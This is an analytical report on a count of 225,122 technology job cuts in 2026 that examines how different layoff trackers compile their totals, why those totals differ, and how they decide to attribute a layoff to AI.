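# The count of 225,122 technology jobs cut in 2026, and how much of it is due to AI

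## What the tracker reported and the terms needed to read it

A layoff tracker is a website or firm that collects reports of job cuts and keeps a running total. Several trackers follow the technology industry, and their totals climbed quickly in 2026. One tracker had counted 225,122 technology jobs cut in 2026 by September 28, across 519 layoff events. A layoff event is one entry in a tracker, usually one round of cuts at one company. Most of the companies involved cited artificial intelligence (AI) as a reason for the cuts.

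The total averages about 831 jobs a day over the 271 days from January 1 to September 28, or about 434 per event. A few events were far larger than average. Voronoi's *Tech Sector Has Cut 100,000 Jobs in 2026; Bigger Wave Still Coming*, a chart based on data from a tracker called SkillSyncer, lists a cut of 30,254 positions at the software company Oracle in March. That would be 13% of the 225,122, or as much as 70 average events. But Rentier Digital's blog post *The 2026 AI layoffs nobody frames right* puts the Oracle figure at about 21,000, which it traces to the company's securities filing. Even so, the five largest cuts on Rentier Digital's list (Oracle, Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft) come to 57,600 jobs, about a quarter of the total.

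### Where the figure came from

The publisher of the 225,122 figure is unconfirmed, because no known report attributes both that number and the 519 events to a named tracker. SkillSyncer is the most likely source, because its earlier totals were rising toward that figure and it reports that AI was cited in most events. Those earlier totals come from secondary accounts: Voronoi for the first four months, the careers site The Interview Guys for late June (in *56% of 2026 Layoffs Now Blame AI*), and Rentier Digital for July 16.

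| Date in 2026 | People | Events | People per event | Events citing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of April | 100,443 | 155 | 648 | not given |
| Late June | 185,894 | 267 | 696 | 150 (56%) |
| July 16 | 201,754 | 302 | 668 | 164 (54%) |
| September 28 (source unconfirmed) | 225,122 | 519 | 434 | "most" companies |

The September row's headcount fits the July row well enough, but its event count fits badly. SkillSyncer would have had to log 217 events in the 74 days between the two rows, nearly three a day, after averaging one and a half a day until then. The new events would also have averaged only 108 people each. Cuts did get smaller in late summer, but the ones AlgeriaTech News lists for August 4 and 5 were all at least twice that size, with more than 500 jobs cut at Zillow, about 220 at Etsy and 250 at TikTok.

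A change in what SkillSyncer records as an event could explain the gap. According to Voronoi, its spring totals left out any layoff for which the company gave only a percentage of staff. If SkillSyncer later began to list such layoffs, they would raise the number of events without adding to the headcount. A backlog of small layoffs entered late would have a similar effect. Both explanations are guesses, and the mismatch is a good reason to treat the attribution to SkillSyncer as tentative.

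The July total also rests on a source with at least one doubtful number. Rentier Digital puts January's technology job cuts at roughly 108,000, but Bloomberg Law's *US Job-Cut Announcements in Tech Keep Rising With AI Adoption* (2026) gives a little over 52,000 for the entire first quarter. That count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm, which employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. Rentier Digital's SkillSyncer figures do continue the series in the other two accounts, but it describes the tracker as covering all sectors, while The Interview Guys call it a tech layoffs tracker. If Rentier Digital is right about that and SkillSyncer is the source, some of the 225,122 jobs may not have been at technology companies.

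Other trackers fit worse. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that TrueUp, a job search platform, had counted 196,349 people laid off by October 23. That is nearly 29,000 short of 225,122, almost four weeks after the date in question. AlgeriaTech News reports that TrueUp had reached 520 events when its headcount was 174,721, which by its stated daily rate was around August 10. TrueUp therefore passed 519 events about seven weeks before the date in question, when its headcount was some 50,000 below 225,122.

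A running total can shrink when a tracker corrects its entries, so TrueUp could still be the source, though this is unlikely. Corrections seem to have lowered the total at Layoffs.fyi's *Tech and Startup Layoff Tracker*, which the startup founder Roger Lee runs. AlgeriaTech News gives the tracker's total for August 6 as 125,759 people at 264 companies. Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026), which seems to date from early September, gives 123,305 people at 289 companies. Both totals are about 100,000 too low for Layoffs.fyi to be the source of the 225,122 count.

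Two more candidates can be ruled out by their figures. IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026; a lakh is 100,000) reports that TradingPlatforms, another site that compiles such counts, had recorded 163,427 layoffs by August 8, with AI cited in 91,215 of them. To reach 225,122 by September 28, its count would have had to grow by about 1,210 a day, compared with an average of 743 a day through August 8. The site layofftracker.us shows a similar total, 226,919 people, but across 2,542 events.

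No later SkillSyncer total is known, so October figures can come only from other trackers. Readers cannot simply treat TrueUp's 196,349 as a continuation of another tracker's series.

### Layoffs, announced cuts and notices

In ordinary use, a layoff happens when an employer ends someone's job because it no longer wants to pay for the position, not because of anything the worker did. USAFacts' *How many people are laid off in the each month?* explains that the US government's broader category, "layoffs and discharges," covers every termination by an employer, including temporary layoffs and dismissals for poor performance. Technology layoff trackers are meant to count layoffs in the ordinary sense, but they mostly collect announcements.

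An announced job cut is a position that an employer says it will eliminate, whether or not anyone has left yet. Rentier Digital points out that companies may spread a reduction over several quarters, or absorb part of it through attrition, which means leaving posts empty as people quit or retire. CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, warns in its economic calendar that the monthly US job-cut report does not separate cuts planned for soon from those planned for much later, and that it misses jobs a company removes in small batches over a long period.

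Meta said in April that it would cut about 8,000 jobs and close 6,000 open roles, according to NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs*. Closing an open role puts nobody out of work, so adding the two figures to get 14,000 lost jobs would be a mistake.

The term "technology job" is also imprecise. Gonzales cautions that TrueUp's total covers everyone affected at technology companies, so a recruiter or lawyer at Amazon counts the same as a programmer. The total would omit a programmer laid off by a bank if the tracker classifies the bank as a finance company.

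Trackers also differ in what they count as a layoff event. One company can have several in a year, so SkillSyncer's data had 155 layoffs at 143 companies by the end of April. Layofftracker.us uses a smaller unit. Its table has separate rows for separate cities, and one row, for Irvine, California, covers a single employee. The 2,542 events on that site and the 519 in the headline are therefore counts of different things.

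The rows on layofftracker.us show both a notice date and a layoff date, as WARN notices do. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act is the US law that requires larger employers to give advance warning, normally 60 days, of a mass layoff or site closure. These notices are firmer evidence than a press report because the employer has to state a place, a number and a date. The two dates can fall in different years, so whoever runs a tracker has to choose which year to count the layoffs in. Several rows, for example, have a notice date of October 28, 2025 and a layoff date of January 26, 2026.

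An AI-attributed layoff is one for which the employer, the press or a tracker names AI as a reason. The label does not establish that AI caused the layoff. Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker*, a companion page to his main count, includes layoffs that a company made to pay for AI investment, to replace people with AI, or to respond to AI's disruption of its market. Only the replacement layoffs involve software taking over the work of the people who left.

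### How trackers came about

Official statistics on layoffs are slow and do not name companies. The US government's monthly estimate comes from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). CFO Brew's *tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* reported that the March 2026 figures came out on May 5, and that their closest category to technology was "professional and business services", which includes many other kinds of work. On April 2, Bloomberg Law had already reported Challenger's count of job cuts announced in March, which listed technology separately.

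Challenger's monthly reports, the older kind of tracker, cover job-cut announcements by US-based employers in all industries and sort them by the reason the employer gave. The newer kind, such as Layoffs.fyi, is a public web page that lists technology companies individually. Lee started Layoffs.fyi in 2020, when startups were cutting staff in the first weeks of the pandemic, and the early site published lists of laid-off employees alongside its count. The site has continued through several rounds of cuts since, and visitors are asked to report any layoffs it has missed.

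Imitators followed, and many of them have something to sell to people worried about their jobs. TrueUp is in the job search business. Programs.com, a directory of online degrees, publishes *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025), which by October 2, 2026 put the year's AI-related layoffs at more than 170,000 people. A large count brings such a site more visitors than a small one, though that does not make the counts wrong. Some of the later tallies also draw on earlier ones, so agreement between two trackers is weaker confirmation than it looks. TradingPlatforms, for example, compiled its list partly from TrueUp and the news site TechCrunch and partly from WARN filings, according to ITEdgeNews' *enterprise tech layoffs hit 13000 in 2026 as servicenow cuts deep*.

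Challenger's count of cuts attributed to AI begins in 2023, and Lee's separate count begins in 2024. Neither covers an earlier downturn, so nobody can say what share of cuts employers would have blamed on AI in, for instance, 2022. Fortune (2026) puts Challenger's total through the end of 2025 at 71,825, of which 54,836 came in 2025. According to Rentier Digital's account of the Challenger reports, employers attributed another 101,743 announced cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous three years combined and about 23% of all cuts announced in that half-year.

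### Three claims in one headline

A reader of the September total might conclude that employers cut 225,122 technology jobs, that most of the companies involved named AI, and that AI eliminated most of those jobs. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The evidence for the number of jobs cut is decent if "cut" means "announced". If the count comes from SkillSyncer, it is based on company statements, securities filings, established news outlets and LinkedIn. It is probably too high where companies never completed the cuts they announced, and too low where they announced cuts without giving a number.

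The claim that most companies named AI is also plausible, though it depends on a generous test. The Interview Guys note that SkillSyncer counts an event as citing AI if AI is mentioned as a contributing factor, based on the companies' own press releases, filings and earnings calls. The share also depends heavily on whether one counts events or people. In July, 54% of SkillSyncer's events cited AI, but those events covered about 168,770 of the 201,754 people in its data, or 84%. Large employers evidently mention AI more often than small ones do.

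A tracker of this kind does not measure how many jobs AI eliminated. If a company lets 1,000 people go and cites weak sales, a reorganization and AI, the tracker counts all 1,000 under AI, even if software took over the work of only 50 of them, or of none. If a company replaces people with software without saying so, the tracker counts none of those cuts under AI. A total of technology jobs cut should include layoffs at both Oracle and Etsy, although AlgeriaTech News reports that Oracle linked its cuts to the adoption of AI across its operations, while Etsy's chief executive said that AI had not driven the cuts there.

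In the first quarter of 2026, the polling firm Gallup asked Americans who were out of work because of a layoff to describe the main reason in their own words, and only 1% named AI or automation. In Challenger's count for March, by contrast, AI accounted for a quarter of announced cuts. The two figures are compatible because Gallup's respondents came from every industry, most had lost their jobs before the large technology cuts of 2026 took effect, and laid-off workers often do not know why the company chose their position. For the same reasons, Gallup's 1% does not imply that AI eliminated about 2,250 of the 225,122 technology jobs.

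## How trackers build a total and why their totals differ

A tracker's total is the sum of the job cuts from each layoff it lists. Totals differ by tens of thousands of jobs because trackers make different decisions about which layoffs to include and how many jobs to count for each.

### Finding a layoff and giving it a number

The people who run trackers can count only the layoffs they learn about. They read press releases, securities filings, WARN notices and news reports, and some also take tips from the public. A cut of 8,000 at Meta is easy to find, but a mid-sized software company can let 30 people go without leaving a public trace. US law generally requires a WARN notice only when at least 50 people at one site are losing their jobs, so many small rounds produce no official record. Fortune (2025) described an analysis by the employer-review site Glassdoor, which found companies moving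 from rare, large rounds to frequent ones of fewer than 50 people. In some data the small rounds already made up the majority.

WARN notices also exist only in the US. RationalFX, a currency broker, tallied 2025 technology layoffs from company announcements, WARN notices and independent reports, and placed 69.7% of them in the US (ITWeb, 2026). Much of that share must be due to how many big technology companies are there, but some of it may be because US layoffs are the easiest to find.

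Some trackers take layoff data from other trackers. TradingPlatforms used Layoffs.fyi and TrueUp, according to HR Dive (2026). LayoffScope, a small anonymous site, also uses Layoffs.fyi, though its operators promise to check each entry against at least two independent sources. A wrong number at Layoffs.fyi can easily spread to TradingPlatforms and LayoffScope.

The tracker next records how many jobs the company is cutting. This is simple when the company gives a number. IANS reported that on July 22 the Israeli software maker Monday.com announced plans to cut about 20% of its staff, or roughly 620 people. Other companies give only a percentage, so the tracker also needs their total headcount. For a private startup, the last public figure may be a year old. If a company's last known headcount was 5,000 and it cuts 10% of its staff, a tracker would record 500 jobs, but the correct number would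 be 400 if the company had already shrunk to 4,000 people before the cut.

In the spring, SkillSyncer left layoffs reported only as a percentage out of its total, which lowers the total. Lee's AI page has separate columns for the number of employees and the percentage, so an entry could list one without the other. A tracker can also estimate the missing number, which may make its total too high or too low.

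Challenger seems to estimate the number of job cuts itself, at least sometimes. In November 2026, the consumer goods maker Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put announced cuts in consumer products at 16,807 that month, the industry's highest figure since at least 2012. Cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. The most likely explanation for both jumps is that Challenger converted the plan into thousands of cuts, recorded them all in November and put most of them in Ohio. Challenger would presumably treat a similar plan from a technology company the same way.

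When a company doesn't disclose how many jobs it cut, trackers may use press estimates. These tend to be round numbers and can come from what a few employees or analysts told a reporter. If the estimate is a range, a tracker that uses the top will count more jobs than one that uses the middle, and neither choice is obviously wrong.

Every tracker that relies on company announcements also undercounts contractor cuts. LayoffScope's operators note that announcements and filings usually cover only full-time employees, and that companies rarely disclose how many contractors they have let go, although the number can be just as large.

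### Deciding what counts as technology, and when and where it happened

There is no standard list of technology companies. TradingPlatforms defines the sector broadly, as its subsectors show. Through August 8 it counted 37,492 layoffs in cloud computing and online software, 22,633 in e-commerce and marketplaces, 16,756 in IT services, 13,592 in social media and 13,308 in enterprise software. It puts Cisco, best known for network equipment, in the enterprise software group.

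The e-commerce group affects comparisons with other trackers the most. Challenger has separate categories for retail and warehousing, so it must decide whether a company that sells goods online is a technology company or a retailer. It also counts financial technology ("FinTech") separately, with 15,034 announced cuts through November. A tracker that classifies payment companies as technology would include many of those cuts in its total.

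Trackers also differ in whether they count only job cuts at technology companies, as TrueUp does, or include technology jobs cut elsewhere. CodeSunset's *Tech Layoff Tracker*, another small anonymous site, includes the technology departments of companies in other industries, such as the bank Citi and the sportswear maker Nike. CFO Brew reported that the carmaker General Motors cut hundreds of IT roles in May, which would count under CodeSunset's definition.

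Trackers then have to assign the layoff a date, and for a long program the announcement and the last day of work can be years apart. CodeSunset has a Citi entry dated January 13, 2026, and notes that the bank announced the plan in January 2024 and is still carrying it out. Counting all of those cuts in 2024 would be as defensible as counting some in 2026.

Dates may also explain why the SkillSyncer data has so few cuts for April. Voronoi gives 28,683 cuts for January, 20,138 for February and 49,802 for March, and a total of 100,443 for the first four months. That leaves 1,820 for April, when TrueUp counted about 18,600 and Meta alone announced about 8,000. SkillSyncer may have dated Meta's cuts to a later month, when people actually left. The chart's data may also stop early in April, in which case the 100,443 covers less than the full four months.

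Layoffs are similarly hard to assign to a country, because a company that cuts jobs in 20 countries often announces one worldwide number. Trackers usually credit the whole number to the place where the company has its headquarters. Early in the year, TechNode Global (2026) ranked Seattle first among cities, with 16,590 layoffs, but that figure covers employees worldwide at companies based there. RationalFX's 2025 tally lists an estimated 11,500 technology layoffs in Ireland, almost as many as in Japan, which has more than 20 times as many people. Ireland is the legal home of several multinational companies, so the figure probably includes many people who never worked there.

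### Repeated rounds and later corrections

Large companies often cut jobs in stages, so a tracker may count the same job twice. If a company announces 10,000 cuts in January and lets the first 3,000 people go in March, a tracker that logs both reports without connecting them counts 13,000. WARN notices make this mistake easier to make, because one announcement may lead to separate notices in several states, each with its own number and date.

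LayoffScope logs each round of layoffs separately. This is accurate as long as every round consists of new cuts, which someone can confirm only by reading the announcements closely. Layoffs.fyi publishes its totals alongside the number of companies, not the number of events, so a company with four rounds adds only one to that number.

Finally, trackers revise old entries. Between August 6 and September 2, Layoffs.fyi's count of companies rose by 25, while its count of people fell by 2,454. If both news reports of these counts are accurate, Lee must have removed more people from old entries than he added in new ones. Otherwise, one of the two outlets may have copied a wrong or outdated number.

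Challenger, Gray & Christmas also corrects its figures. *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026), its report for December 2025, flags a correction to the November report. Dated monthly reports leave a record of earlier figures, while a continuously updated web page leaves one only if somebody saves a copy.

### Oracle's three numbers

Several of these problems affect the count for Oracle, the largest entry of the year. SkillSyncer lists 30,254 cuts at the company, all in March. TradingPlatforms lists 25,254, over several rounds since January. Rentier Digital uses the fall in headcount that Oracle's annual filing reportedly shows, about 21,000 in a year.

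The first two numbers differ by exactly 5,000, which would be a strange coincidence if the trackers had counted independently. More likely, both started with the same precise figure of 254, perhaps from a small filing, and added different round estimates for the main cut, 30,000 in one case and 25,000 in the other. If this guess is right, the last three digits make the entries look far more exact than they are. TrueUp also attributes about 30,000 jobs to Oracle's March layoff, according to CFO Brew.

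The third number measures something else. A change in headcount is a net employment change, which means hires minus all departures:

net employment change = hires − layoffs − all other departures

Many combinations of layoffs, other departures and hiring would reduce headcount by 21,000. Oracle could have laid off 30,254 people, lost another 10,000 to resignation and retirement, and hired 19,254. It could also have laid off 12,000, lost 14,000 in other ways and hired 5,000. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. The filing therefore does not show that Oracle laid off 21,000 people, and it does not by itself rule out the larger numbers.

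The periods also differ. Oracle's financial year ends on May 31, so its filing compares headcount in May 2026 with May 2025. That period includes cuts Oracle began making in late 2025, which a count for 2026 should leave out. But employees who had received notice and were still on the payroll on May 31 would remain in the headcount.

Still, the filing is some evidence against 30,254. If Oracle cut that many people and all of them had left by the end of May, it would have had to hire over 9,000 more people than it lost to resignations, retirements and other departures, in a year when it was making deep cuts. The layoffs of late 2025 would raise the required hiring further. With TradingPlatforms' number, the gap would be about 4,250, which is easier to believe. The larger figure could be right if many of those laid off were still serving out their notice, or if Oracle was hiring heavily in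 one part of the business while shrinking another.

Challenger seems to have counted the Oracle layoff in yet another way. Bloomberg Law reported that Challenger's March count for the entire technology sector was 18,720, so it cannot have recorded 30,000 cuts at Oracle that month. It may have counted only part of the layoff, used a lower estimate, or put some of the cuts in April, when its technology count rose to 33,361.

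### How much one entry can move a total

Replacing 30,254 with 21,000 would lower SkillSyncer's spring total from 100,443 to 91,189, or 9%. The same change would lower the 225,122 figure by only 4%, but those 9,254 jobs are as many as about 86 of the smaller events that apparently entered the count after mid-July.

The effect on monthly figures is much bigger. According to Voronoi, Oracle accounted for about 61% of SkillSyncer's cuts in March. Without Oracle, the March total falls from 49,802 to 19,548, slightly below February's and well below January's. Most of the spring surge in SkillSyncer's data came from Oracle, and nobody outside the company seems to know how many jobs it cut to within several thousand.

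Other trackers' totals are also concentrated in a few companies. TradingPlatforms had recorded 163,427 layoffs by August 8, and about a quarter of them were at Oracle (25,254) and Amazon (16,600), according to HR Dive's account of the list. Classifying Amazon as a retailer could lower the total by about 10%.

Challenger does not publish a comparable running list of companies, but its technology cuts are concentrated in a few months. CME Group (2026) reports 38,242 cuts in May. March, April and May together account for 90,323, half of the technology cuts Challenger recorded from January through November. August had only 6,103, the lowest monthly count of the year to that point.

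A few very large layoffs raise the average size. SkillSyncer's average through July 16 was 668 people per layoff, or 570 without Oracle. The typical layoff was probably far smaller than either figure, but calculating the median would require the full list of entries.

Similar totals are weak evidence that two trackers' lists match, because a disagreement about one large company can be offset by differences elsewhere. Index.dev (2026), a hiring platform's collection of layoff statistics, gives TrueUp's 2025 total of 245,953 people in 783 events and lists the chipmaker Intel at 27,159. RationalFX listed Intel at about 34,000 that year, yet its total of 244,851 is within half a percent of TrueUp's. RationalFX's entries for all other companies must therefore have added up to about 7,900 fewer people than TrueUp's.

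### SkillSyncer's small late events

If the September figure of 225,122 comes from SkillSyncer, the makeup of its list changed after mid-July. The change is clearer in the average for each period than in the running average.

| Period in 2026 | New events | New people | People per new event |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to spring | 155 | 100,443 | 648 |
| Spring to late June | 112 | 85,451 | 763 |
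| Late June to July 16 | 35 | 15,860 | 453 |
| July 16 to September 28 (source unconfirmed) | 217 | 23,368 | 108 |

The increase in the number of people cut is believable because two other counts, which use different methods, rose at similar rates. The increase averages about 316 people a day over the 74 days of the last period. TrueUp's count rose by roughly 290 a day between about August 10 and October 23, and Challenger's technology count rose by some 32,000 from July through October, or about 260 a day. All three counts show that cuts were slow in late summer and autumn.

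SkillSyncer had added 217 events by September 28, almost twice the 113 it would have added at its earlier pace. If 113 of the events accounted for all the people added to the count, they would average 207 people each, close to the cuts at Etsy and TikTok in early August. The other 104 or so events would then include few people or none.

Newly listed layoffs reported only as percentages, or a backlog of small layoffs entered late, could produce such entries. Actually Useful Extensions, a browser add-on seller's blog and not a strong source, compared the two trackers for the spring. It gave at least 155 events and more than 100,000 people for SkillSyncer, and 249 events and 95,878 people for TrueUp. If those figures are right, TrueUp listed at least 94 events missing from SkillSyncer, and most of them must have been small, because TrueUp's headcount was lower.

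Both explanations fit the gap of about 100 events, so the totals cannot show which is right, but SkillSyncer's list of entries could. Late additions would have dates before July 16, while layoffs reported only as a percentage would have no headcount. If neither pattern appeared, the case for SkillSyncer as the source of the 225,122 figure would be considerably weaker.

### Five totals compared

The table gives the most recent known total for each tracker. SkillSyncer's 2025 figure is calculated from the average of 564 people a day that Rentier Digital reports. The 2025 figure for Layoffs.fyi is NerdWallet's count of 122,549 technology layoffs, which evidently comes from that tracker.

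| Tracker | Scope | 2026 total | As of | All of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSyncer | Layoffs with a known headcount; accounts differ on whether it covers only technology | 201,754 | July 16 | about 206,000 |
| TrueUp | Everyone affected at technology companies worldwide, including announced cuts | 196,349 | October 23 | 245,953 |
| Layoffs.fyi | Technology companies and startups worldwide | 123,305 | September 2 | about 122,500 |
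| TradingPlatforms | Technology companies worldwide, partly from other trackers | 163,427 | August 8 | about 245,000 |
| Challenger | Cuts announced by US-based technology employers | 178,450 | November 30 | 154,445 |

The dates differ by as much as four and a half months, so the order of the totals means little. Around August 10, TrueUp counted 174,721 people laid off, TradingPlatforms counted 163,427, and Layoffs.fyi counted about 125,000. SkillSyncer had passed 200,000 more than three weeks earlier. Even across these closer dates, the highest count was about 60% above the lowest.

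Challenger's count is higher than that of Layoffs.fyi, even though Challenger covers only US-based employers and Layoffs.fyi covers the world. Challenger recorded 139,156 technology cuts in the first half of the year, while Layoffs.fyi had recorded 123,305 by the end of August. Challenger's count by then was at least 145,259, excluding any cuts in July.

Challenger counts only cuts by US-based employers, but a US count should still be a large part of any global one, since about 70% of the layoffs in RationalFX's 2025 tally were in the US. Challenger's total may also include some jobs abroad, because "US-based" refers to the employer rather than the workplace, and American companies sometimes announce a single worldwide number.

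Challenger also counts planned job cuts, however far off they are. CME Group cautions that Challenger's figures do not separate layoffs from positions that companies will not refill when employees leave. If Challenger treats a technology company's five-year plan as it apparently treated Procter & Gamble's plan, it counts all the cuts in one month. A site that records layoffs as they happen would show a smaller number for the same plan, at least at first.

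The trackers also use different sources. According to CME Group, Challenger's report is based on mass-layoff data from state labor departments, which can include companies that no journalist wrote about. Layoffs.fyi relies more on public reports and tips, and its total covered just 289 companies in early September.

Differing definitions of technology probably narrow the gap. Challenger counts FinTech separately, so its technology total leaves out companies that a startup tracker would likely include. Adding FinTech would raise Challenger's total through November from 178,450 to 193,484 and widen the gap.

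How much each of these differences contributes to the gap is unknown, because finding out would require matching the two lists company by company. The gap does not come from Challenger recording more cuts for every big layoff, as its March figure shows. The gap seems to have opened in the spring. In April, Challenger recorded 33,361 technology cuts in the US, while TrueUp, another global tracker, had about 18,600 worldwide.

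### Whether 2026 has passed 2025

Layoffs.fyi's count for 2026 passed its count for all of 2025 during the summer. AlgeriaTech News reported that this had happened by August 6, and Free Press Journal reported it again in early September. The September total was only about 750 people above the 2025 figure that NerdWallet gives. Layoffs.fyi's total had an unexplained drop of more than three times that size over the previous month, so another such drop could have temporarily put the 2026 count back below the 2025 count.

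By contrast, TrueUp's 2026 total was still 49,604 short of its 2025 total on October 23. To close the gap by the end of December, TrueUp would have to add about 719 people a day. Since August it had added fewer than half that many a day, a pace that would bring the 2026 total to around 217,000. TradingPlatforms' count was also far below its 2025 total when last reported.

TrueUp counts twice as many layoffs as Layoffs.fyi for 2025, but as of August its 2026 total was only about 40% higher. One possible reason is that very large layoffs, like Oracle's, make up more of the 2026 total. Every tracker includes those, so TrueUp would gain less from including medium-sized layoffs that Layoffs.fyi misses. The 2026 data are concentrated in large layoffs, which fits this explanation, but a change in either site's methods could also have narrowed the gap.

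Early projections of the year's total were too high. In March, IBTimes UK's *Tech Layoffs Surge to 59,000 in 2026* (2026) suggested the total could reach 265,000 by December, based on TrueUp's average of 704 job losses a day. Oman Observer's *Global tech workforce shrinks by over 156,000 jobs* (2026) projected 290,842, based on TradingPlatforms' count of 156,975 for the first half. By August 8, TradingPlatforms' count had risen by only 6,452. Both projections extended the pace of a period that included some of the largest layoffs in the industry's history.

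Challenger's figures show the slowdown best, because they compare the same months in both years. In the first half of 2026, its technology count was 83% above the first half of 2025, but through November it was only 16% above. The gap narrowed because technology companies announced about 39,300 cuts from July through November, about half the 77,300 they announced in the same months of 2025. Even with this slowdown, Challenger's total for 2026 had passed its total for all of 2025 by the end of October.

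## How a layoff is labelled as due to AI

After a tracker records a layoff and its size, a person or a program reads what the company and the press said about it and applies a rule to decide whether to label it AI-attributed. The label may be a yes, a no or a category. Trackers read different sources and apply different rules, so one can count a layoff as due to AI while another counts it as an ordinary reorganization.

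### What the label is based on

The labels are based mostly on what companies say about themselves. SkillSyncer relies on press releases, securities filings and earnings calls, in which executives present quarterly results and take questions from analysts. CodeSunset also accepts internal memos that it has verified. Duarte, who compiles the Programs.com list, uses company disclosures, earnings calls and major news reports.

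Any tracker would label Angi's layoffs as due to AI, because the home-services site said it was cutting about 350 jobs "in light of AI-driven efficiency improvements". Meta's April cut of about 8,000 jobs is harder to label. According to *AI Layoffs 2026*, a guide by Tech Jack Solutions, a Michigan firm that runs its own layoff tracker, Meta cited "efficiency" in its internal memo, and the cut was linked to AI because of the company's heavy capital spending on the technology. A tracker that uses only the memo would probably leave AI out, while one that uses the news coverage would probably include it.

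### The rules side by side

| Tracker | Who has to make the link to AI | What link is enough |
|---|---|---|
| SkillSyncer | The company | Any mention of AI, automation or machine learning as a contributing factor |
| Layoffs.fyi | The company or the press | Cutting jobs to fund AI, to replace people with AI, or to respond to AI's disruption of the market |
| CodeSunset | Company leaders, internal memos or credible sources | AI tools, automation or productivity gains from AI as one factor |
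| Programs.com | The company or major media | AI or automation "directly named as a driver" |
| Tech Jack Solutions ("AI-Direct" label) | The company | An explicit reference to AI in a press release or filing |
| Challenger | The employer | AI as the single reason under which Challenger files the cut |

SkillSyncer has the least strict standard for how closely a layoff must be linked to AI. Layoffs.fyi is less strict about who makes the link and accepts a journalist's account. Lee's rule for Layoffs.fyi would also cover a company that dismissed 500 salespeople to pay for chips.

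The labels don't always follow the written rules, though. CodeSunset says it does not assume AI played a part if a company doesn't mention it. But it gives an AI label to 30,000 cuts at the delivery company UPS, and its note on them lists only attrition, voluntary departures and building closures. It also labels a January cut of 1,500 at Meta as AI-attributed because Meta was moving money from virtual reality to AI research and smart glasses. That would meet Layoffs.fyi's test, but CodeSunset's rule doesn't cover funding.

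Duarte's list has similar problems. It includes 1,700 job cuts at ASML, a Dutch company whose machines make advanced chips. The entry's only connection to AI is that the AI boom had brought ASML record orders, which is not a reason to attribute the cuts to AI. CodeSunset marks the same layoff as not attributed to AI.

Trackers can also relabel layoffs, or add old ones, long after they happened. In late June, The Interview Guys reported that Programs.com had counted about 18,000 AI-related layoffs for 2024 and more than 100,000 for 2025. By October, Duarte's totals for those years were 42,698 and 150,606. The 2024 figure now includes a target of 20,000 job cuts at Citigroup, which would explain most of that year's increase if it was a late addition. CodeSunset does not attribute the Citigroup cuts to AI. The revisions also make the increase in 2026 look smaller. In June, the site's count for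 the first half of 2026 was about 50% above its count for all of 2025. By October, its count for 2026 had grown but was only 15% above the revised 2025 figure.

### Challenger's one reason per cut

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report June 2026* (2026) sorts job cuts by reason into 24 categories, including one for employers that gave no reason. It attributes 101,743 cuts in the first half of the year to AI, 82,115 to market and economic conditions, 78,570 to closings and 54,661 to restructuring. The 24 categories add up to 443,604, the total number of cuts announced in those six months, so Challenger counts each cut under only one reason.

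This does not explain how Challenger counts cuts when an employer gives several reasons. It could assign them all to the main reason or divide them among the reasons, and the table's total would be the same either way. Its 2025 figures suggest that it may assign each announcement to a single reason. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* attributes exactly 7,000 cuts to AI in September 2025, which looks like the total from one or two complete announcements.

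When a company names AI as one of several reasons for a layoff, Challenger might file the whole layoff under restructuring. It might instead file thousands of cuts under AI when AI explains only some of them.

Challenger's AI category, like Layoffs.fyi's rule, seems to include cuts that free up money for AI as well as cuts where AI replaces workers. When the April figures came out, Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that the money for the roles was going to AI whether or not AI was taking over the work, according to CME Group.

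AI's rank among the reasons for job cuts depends partly on how finely Challenger divides the others. Challenger lists economic conditions, cost-cutting, falling demand and financial losses separately. Combined into one category, they would have been the leading reason in the first half of 2026, with 127,411 cuts, about a quarter more than AI.

Cuts due to AI are also hard to separate from cuts due to older kinds of automation. Challenger has a separate category called "technological update", which it described in 2025 as covering automation and possibly the introduction of AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2025* (2025) lists 20,219 cuts announced in that category by the end of August 2025, compared with 10,375 that employers explicitly attributed to AI. In the first half of 2026, AI was the larger category, with 101,743 cuts compared with 1,353 for technological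 updates.

Some of the growth in the AI count may therefore come from a change in wording. An employer that would have said "automation" in early 2025 may have said "AI" a year later about much the same project. From January through August, the AI count was 11 times as high in 2026 as in 2025. With technological updates added in both years, the increase is a little under fourfold, so the change in wording could explain much of the rise, but not all of it.

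Challenger recorded 52,050 technology job cuts for all reasons in the first quarter, which is its half-year technology total of 139,156 minus the cuts in April, May and June. Tech Jack Solutions wrongly describes the 52,050 as technology layoffs in which AI was a contributing factor. Challenger attributed 27,645 cuts to AI that quarter, across all industries.

### Why one tracker gets 56% and another 7.8%

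Tech Jack Solutions sorts layoffs into four tiers. "AI-Direct" means the company explicitly cited AI, and "AI-Adjacent" means it described a restructuring in the context of adopting AI. "Business Cycle" covers traditional economic reasons, and "Mixed" combinations. A large language model assigns the tiers, and the site marks the results as unreviewed.

The payments company Block is one of the clearer AI-Direct cases, because when it cut about 4,000 jobs, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI was replacing tasks. The guide also puts the software maker Atlassian in that tier, because of a remark about needing a different mix of skills for the AI era. It puts Crypto.com in AI-Adjacent, though it notes that AI adoption was cited there and only the causation was disputed. By the site's own definition, Crypto.com seems to fit AI-Direct at least as well as Atlassian does.

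The Interview Guys report that 7.8% of the events in Tech Jack Solutions' tracker were AI-Direct and 83.8% were Business Cycle, while SkillSyncer found that 56% of events cited AI. They attribute the 48-point gap to definitions and say that both trackers covered the same layoffs, but the lists are quite different. Tech Jack Solutions covers about 500 events from 2024 to 2026 in all industries, and employers rarely mentioned AI in 2024.

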